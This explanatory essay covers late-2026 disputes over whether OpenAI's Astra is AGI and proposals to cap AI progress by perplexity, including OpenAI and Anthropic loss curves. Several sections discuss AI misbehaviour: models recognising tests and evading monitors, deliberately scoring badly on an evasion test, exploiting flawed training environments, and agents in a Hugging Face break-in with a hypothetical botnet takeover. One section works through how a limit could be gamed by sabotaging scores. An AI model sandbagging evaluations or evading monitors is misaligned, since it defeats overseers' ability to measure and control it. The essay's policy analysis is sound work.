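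Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that AGI has no definition stable enough to measure anything against. That is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim, but it would also prevent anyone from showing that Astra isn't AGI. Ben Goertzel, who had used the model, told Musser that it lacked a creative spark and did only what he could do himself, but faster. The second complaint is odd, because a machine that could do everything an AI researcher can do, and faster, would satisfy most definitions of AGI.

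Marcus's objection is the strongest because it concerns evidence that is actually missing. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results show that it can learn within a game that has a clear goal. A job usually has several goals, some of them unstated, and Astra's least impressive results were on the tests closest to ordinary jobs. On Artificial Analysis's general index, a broad mix of tests, Astra scored 61.2, against 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Any argument that Astra's general ability made it AGI would therefore also apply to Fable 5.1.

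### What later results changed

The argument about creativity has since weakened. Astra had already helped with a well-known problem about prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186.

Within days of the launch, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI lacks creativity, at least in mathematics. But AGI Society rightly warns against crediting Astra with what a different system did, because a company can have several models with different impressive abilities without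 having one that is general.

Evidence from ordinary work has changed less. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarised a study in which AI coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review it all. In November, even Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not meet the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Since September, the case for a very high level of ability has therefore strengthened much more than the case for breadth and independence.

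### What followed

The claim had no contractual effect, because OpenAI's payments to Microsoft had stopped depending on AGI in April. Brockman could therefore speak more freely than a year earlier.

The claim did not affect safety policy either, since OpenAI based its precautions for Astra on the model's "Critical" cybersecurity rating. Legal thresholds in Europe and California depend on the amount of computing used in training, and no regulator certifies AGI.

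OpenAI had a good deal at stake commercially, because it was preparing to sell shares and Anthropic had been ahead of it. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said Astra put OpenAI at the state of the art for the first time in about a year. OpenAI was also charging two and a half times as much for Astra as for Sol, so it needed customers to believe that the new model was different in kind. Altman's sales pitch that month avoided the term AGI but promised more than most definitions of AGI require. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* reports him saying that, with Astra, anyone starting a company has "genius-level employees in every area of expertise".

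On the first trading day after Huang's post, shares in CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%, while Nvidia's fell 2%. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices are a poor guide to AGI because faster growth would also raise interest rates, and higher rates make future profits worth less today. If inflation-adjusted interest rates rose from 2% to 10%, $100 of profit ten years away would be worth about $39 today instead of $82.

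Halperin would watch real interest rates, which doesn't require a definition of AGI. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should raise real rates by about one point, so growth of 10% a year should push them to about 10%. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release barely moved them. A study he cites, by the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, found that long-term US government bond yields have on average fallen by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases.

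## The proposal to set shared limits by perplexity, November and December 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published less than two weeks after Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the July break-in at Hugging Face alarmed him. It did little damage, but he worried that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet.

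Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argues that an extra year or two of safety work could now greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, companies would continue training models, but each would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

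A limit on the rate of progress needs a unit of measurement, and AGI can't serve as one while people disagree about whether it has already arrived. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests but hadn't named a concrete measure. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

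### How perplexity works

During pretraining, a language model learns to give every possible next word in a text a probability. A tester can check how much probability it gave to the words that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Here *N* is the number of words in the test text, *p₁* is the probability the model gave to the first word, *p₂* is the probability it gave to the second word after seeing the first, and so on. The symbol ln means the natural logarithm.

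Suppose the text is "cats chase mice", and the model gives "cats" a probability of 1/8, "chase" 1/4 and "mice" 1/2. The natural logarithms are −2.08, −1.39 and −0.69, which add up to −4.16. The log-perplexity is 4.16 divided by 3, or 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as choosing between four equally likely words each time. A model that gave every word a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

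Real models predict tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Researchers also call log-perplexity "cross-entropy loss", or simply loss.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that perplexity tracks the main source of progress in AI. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a computer can store predictable text in few bits. In his view, most AI techniques use the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on an enormous amount of data. Prediction can require real ability. For example, a model must be able to do a long calculation to reliably predict its last line.

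### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements, made on private code that the company had kept out of its training data:

| Point on the curve | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Models begin to produce major mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
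| Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | About 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50% |

The published numbers are log-perplexities, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to each token. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, calls the numbers perplexity scores, but perplexity can't be lower than 1. The difference would matter in a formal agreement, because no model could reach a limit set at "a perplexity of 0.7".

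Small differences in log-perplexity add up over a long text. Log-perplexity fell by 0.15 per token between GPT-4 and the models that began to produce major mathematics. Over 100 tokens, that adds up to 15, so the later models give the correct passage a probability about three million times as high.

According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's models therefore went from roughly 0.9 to 0.76 in about a year. At that pace, the remaining drop of 0.06 would take about five months.

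Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. A falling score is therefore a reason to expect new capabilities from the next model, but a biologist or a security engineer can't use it to decide what to test for.

Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, which makes the disclosure more credible than one that didn't help competitors. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the disclosure and called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits.

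### Limits tied to monitoring

Pachocki expects models in the 0.68–0.70 range to be more capable and harder to check. He thinks current methods of auditing alignment will work less well on them, and that they will more often recognise when they are being tested or trained. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time they first use them, and to review each other's safety arguments as adversaries would.

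He also proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Developers who reached the milestone could continue to the next limit.

The proposal has the same if-then form as the companies' safety frameworks, but its trigger is general instead of tied to specific dangers. Pachocki describes perplexity as a possible shared benchmark for general intelligence, so a limit based on it could also cover dangers that nobody has thought to list. Applying the limit would not require deciding whether a system is AGI.

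On November 30, Altman and Brockman signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman called the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. The essay argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its two principles are that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. It refers to perplexity as a way to measure progress.

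Perplexity doesn't fit the phrase "relative to people" very well. It is used to compare one model's predictions with another's, and a person can be an excellent programmer without being good at guessing the next fragment of someone else's code.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the post, Downes (2026) dismisses it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if each limit comes with a real condition for passing it. But neither OpenAI text gives the number for the first limit, names an organisation to measure whether a company has reached it, or sets a penalty for crossing it. Stanciuc reports only that companies would agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. Davidmanheim (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that three of the essay's defenders soon explained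 that it wasn't meant as a specific proposal.

That is a reasonable way to start a discussion. It does mean that in early December no company had promised to stop anywhere.

### Different text and different tokens

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. In the example above, the logarithms for "cats chase mice" add up to 4.16, ignoring the sign, or 1.39 per token over three tokens. A company whose software splits the sentence into five tokens would report 0.83 for an equally good prediction. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a shared per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit.

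The essay's defenders replied that this is easy to correct. If both companies divide by the number of characters instead (15, counting spaces), they both report 0.28.

Choosing the test text is a harder problem. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might come partly from how the company measured it. The test used code, and recent models train on more code than earlier ones, so their scores could improve faster than their general ability. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and admits it had little held-out text to test on.

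Some evidence suggests that the focus on code doesn't matter much. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured 19 openly available models on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts. The scores on the three collections were closely correlated, and the choice of collection hardly affected the results.

Anthropic replied to OpenAI on December 4 with its own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, praised Pachocki's disclosure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and said he was "responding in kind". Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that each laboratory uses its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Comparing steepness can also be misleading, because if one company uses twice as many tokens per word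 as another, the same improvement produces only half the drop in its score.

### Ability gained after pretraining

Kaplan's main objection is that loss measures only pretraining. Later reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing the pretrained model's loss.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) ("Research from Anthropic") lists the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's internal index, which combines many abilities:

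| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The effect is smaller among Anthropic's own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

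OpenAI's perplexity curve was nearly flat while the company developed its first reasoning models. This is strong evidence against using perplexity alone, and it also weakens Pachocki's claim that new capabilities come mainly from better compression. The objection doesn't defeat his proposal, because he wrote "perplexity and other measurements", but the limits would have to rely heavily on those other measurements.

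Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would still be possible under a cap on perplexity, by fitting a formula to 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula predicted each model's ability score from its release date and the log-perplexity of its underlying pretrained model, adjusted for differences in tokens. The scores came from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

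At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed perplexity was about 52% as fast, with a plausible range of 35–75%. If that ratio held under a cap, two years of capped development would produce roughly as much progress as one year without a cap.

Ivanov treats this as the most a cap could achieve. The companies in the sample were free to improve both stages of training, but if they could no longer improve pretraining, they would presumably put more money and staff into the remaining stages. The leading companies' private models may also behave differently from open ones. Still, halving the speed of progress would be a considerable slowdown, and might even be the right amount.

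### Scoring badly on purpose

A perplexity limit would give developers, who usually want good benchmark scores, a reason to want bad ones. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z because it assigns that letter zero probability. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

Much subtler tampering would be enough. Suppose one token makes up 1% of the test text, and a developer adjusts its model to give that token a thousandth of the proper probability. This would add ln(1,000) ÷ 100, or about 0.07, to the log-perplexity. A model at 0.69, in the middle of Pachocki's range, would then score 0.76, a level OpenAI has already reached. The developer could undo the change after the test.

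凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the AI speed-limit idea") reports Kaplan's view that companies could avoid a limit in this way while giving up almost nothing. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks companies' safety policies, agreed that companies could easily raise perplexity while barely affecting useful abilities. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible measures, unless a company deliberately sabotages its results on a particular set of texts.

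This problem is less serious if someone outside the company can examine more than the final score. An evaluator with access to the model and its training records would have a good chance of noticing an unnatural gap in its predictions. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. These evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product.

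### Where the effort would go

Kaplan also thinks a cap on pretraining could make AI more dangerous by pushing companies towards reinforcement learning, which he believes carries a greater risk of misalignment. A model practising in a flawed training environment can learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of training environments and evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents.

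Kaplan recommends tracking three things besides loss:

- the model's overall ability after all its training
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

Research acceleration and evasion are closer to the dangers that worry both companies, but they are harder to measure than perplexity. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the analysis, and a model like Astra could deliberately do badly on a test of evasion. Perplexity is simpler to measure because a tester reads the probabilities directly from the pretrained model. It is also available before reinforcement learning begins, and Kaplan says researchers can use it to forecast how strong the finished model will be.

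Limiting computing power is the main alternative to limiting what models can do. Stein-Perlman prefers it because a company that stops at a perplexity limit can keep discovering better training methods, and could then advance very quickly once the limit no longer applied. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest capping the computing power a company uses to make AI more capable, while letting it use the rest for safety work. Because a company could try to relabel its capabilities research as safety research, Westover and Sheffield would rather count too many activities as capabilities research than too few.

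A limit on the computing used to train a single model, like the legal thresholds in Europe and California, would probably do less than a limit on perplexity. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's co-founders, disclosed on the same day that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve, revealing three generations of powerful internal models"). These included models that were the most capable of their time. A METR employee, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a better basis for limits than computing alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently.

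### The five questions

The same five questions apply to this proposal as to any other milestone. It would be much easier to check if it included a common test set, scored per character, and an independent organisation to run the test.

| Question | As proposed in November 2026 | With a common test and an independent measurer |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit? | Developers, by agreement; no number yet | No change |
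| Who measures? | Each developer, so far on its own text | The independent organisation, on text it keeps secret |
| Who gains from an early or late finding? | A developer near the limit gains from a worse score | The same, but a false score is harder to produce |
| Who can change the limit? | Not specified | No change, but nobody can quietly switch to an easier test |
| What follows? | Development stops at the limit until monitoring improves; no penalty | No change |

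The measurer would need the pretrained model itself, which companies seldom release, so it would probably have to work inside the companies. It would also have to measure unannounced models, because testing only public ones could miss a company's strongest model. Anthropic's curve ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

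Using a secret and varied collection of test texts would also make the limit harder to evade. If developers knew that the test consisted of code, they could leave most code out of pretraining and teach programming later.

Even perfect measurement wouldn't show where to set the limit. Pachocki's range is an extrapolation from one company's curve, and no one knows whether the danger begins at 0.70, at 0.65, or at 0.76 with better reinforcement learning. The condition for moving past the limit also needs a definition, because "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors" could mean any new monitor. A checkable version might require the monitor to catch 95 out of 100 acts of sabotage by models that an outside team had trained to evade it. Stein-Perlman raised a more basic objection to Davidmanheim's post, doubting that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe.

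Independent measurement doesn't remove the companies' interests either. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A general slowdown could help the leader stay ahead, but a perplexity limit would first stop the company that is best at pretraining, and would favour one that relies more on reinforcement learning. Since the two published curves don't share a scale, outsiders can't tell which company the limit would help.

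Governments could impose the missing penalty. In his September essay, Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors by itself, and regulate the pace of the most advanced models more generally.

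Existing law provides a much weaker constraint. If a large developer wrote a perplexity limit into its safety framework, California could fine it for breaking the limit, but the developer could still loosen the limit if it published the change.
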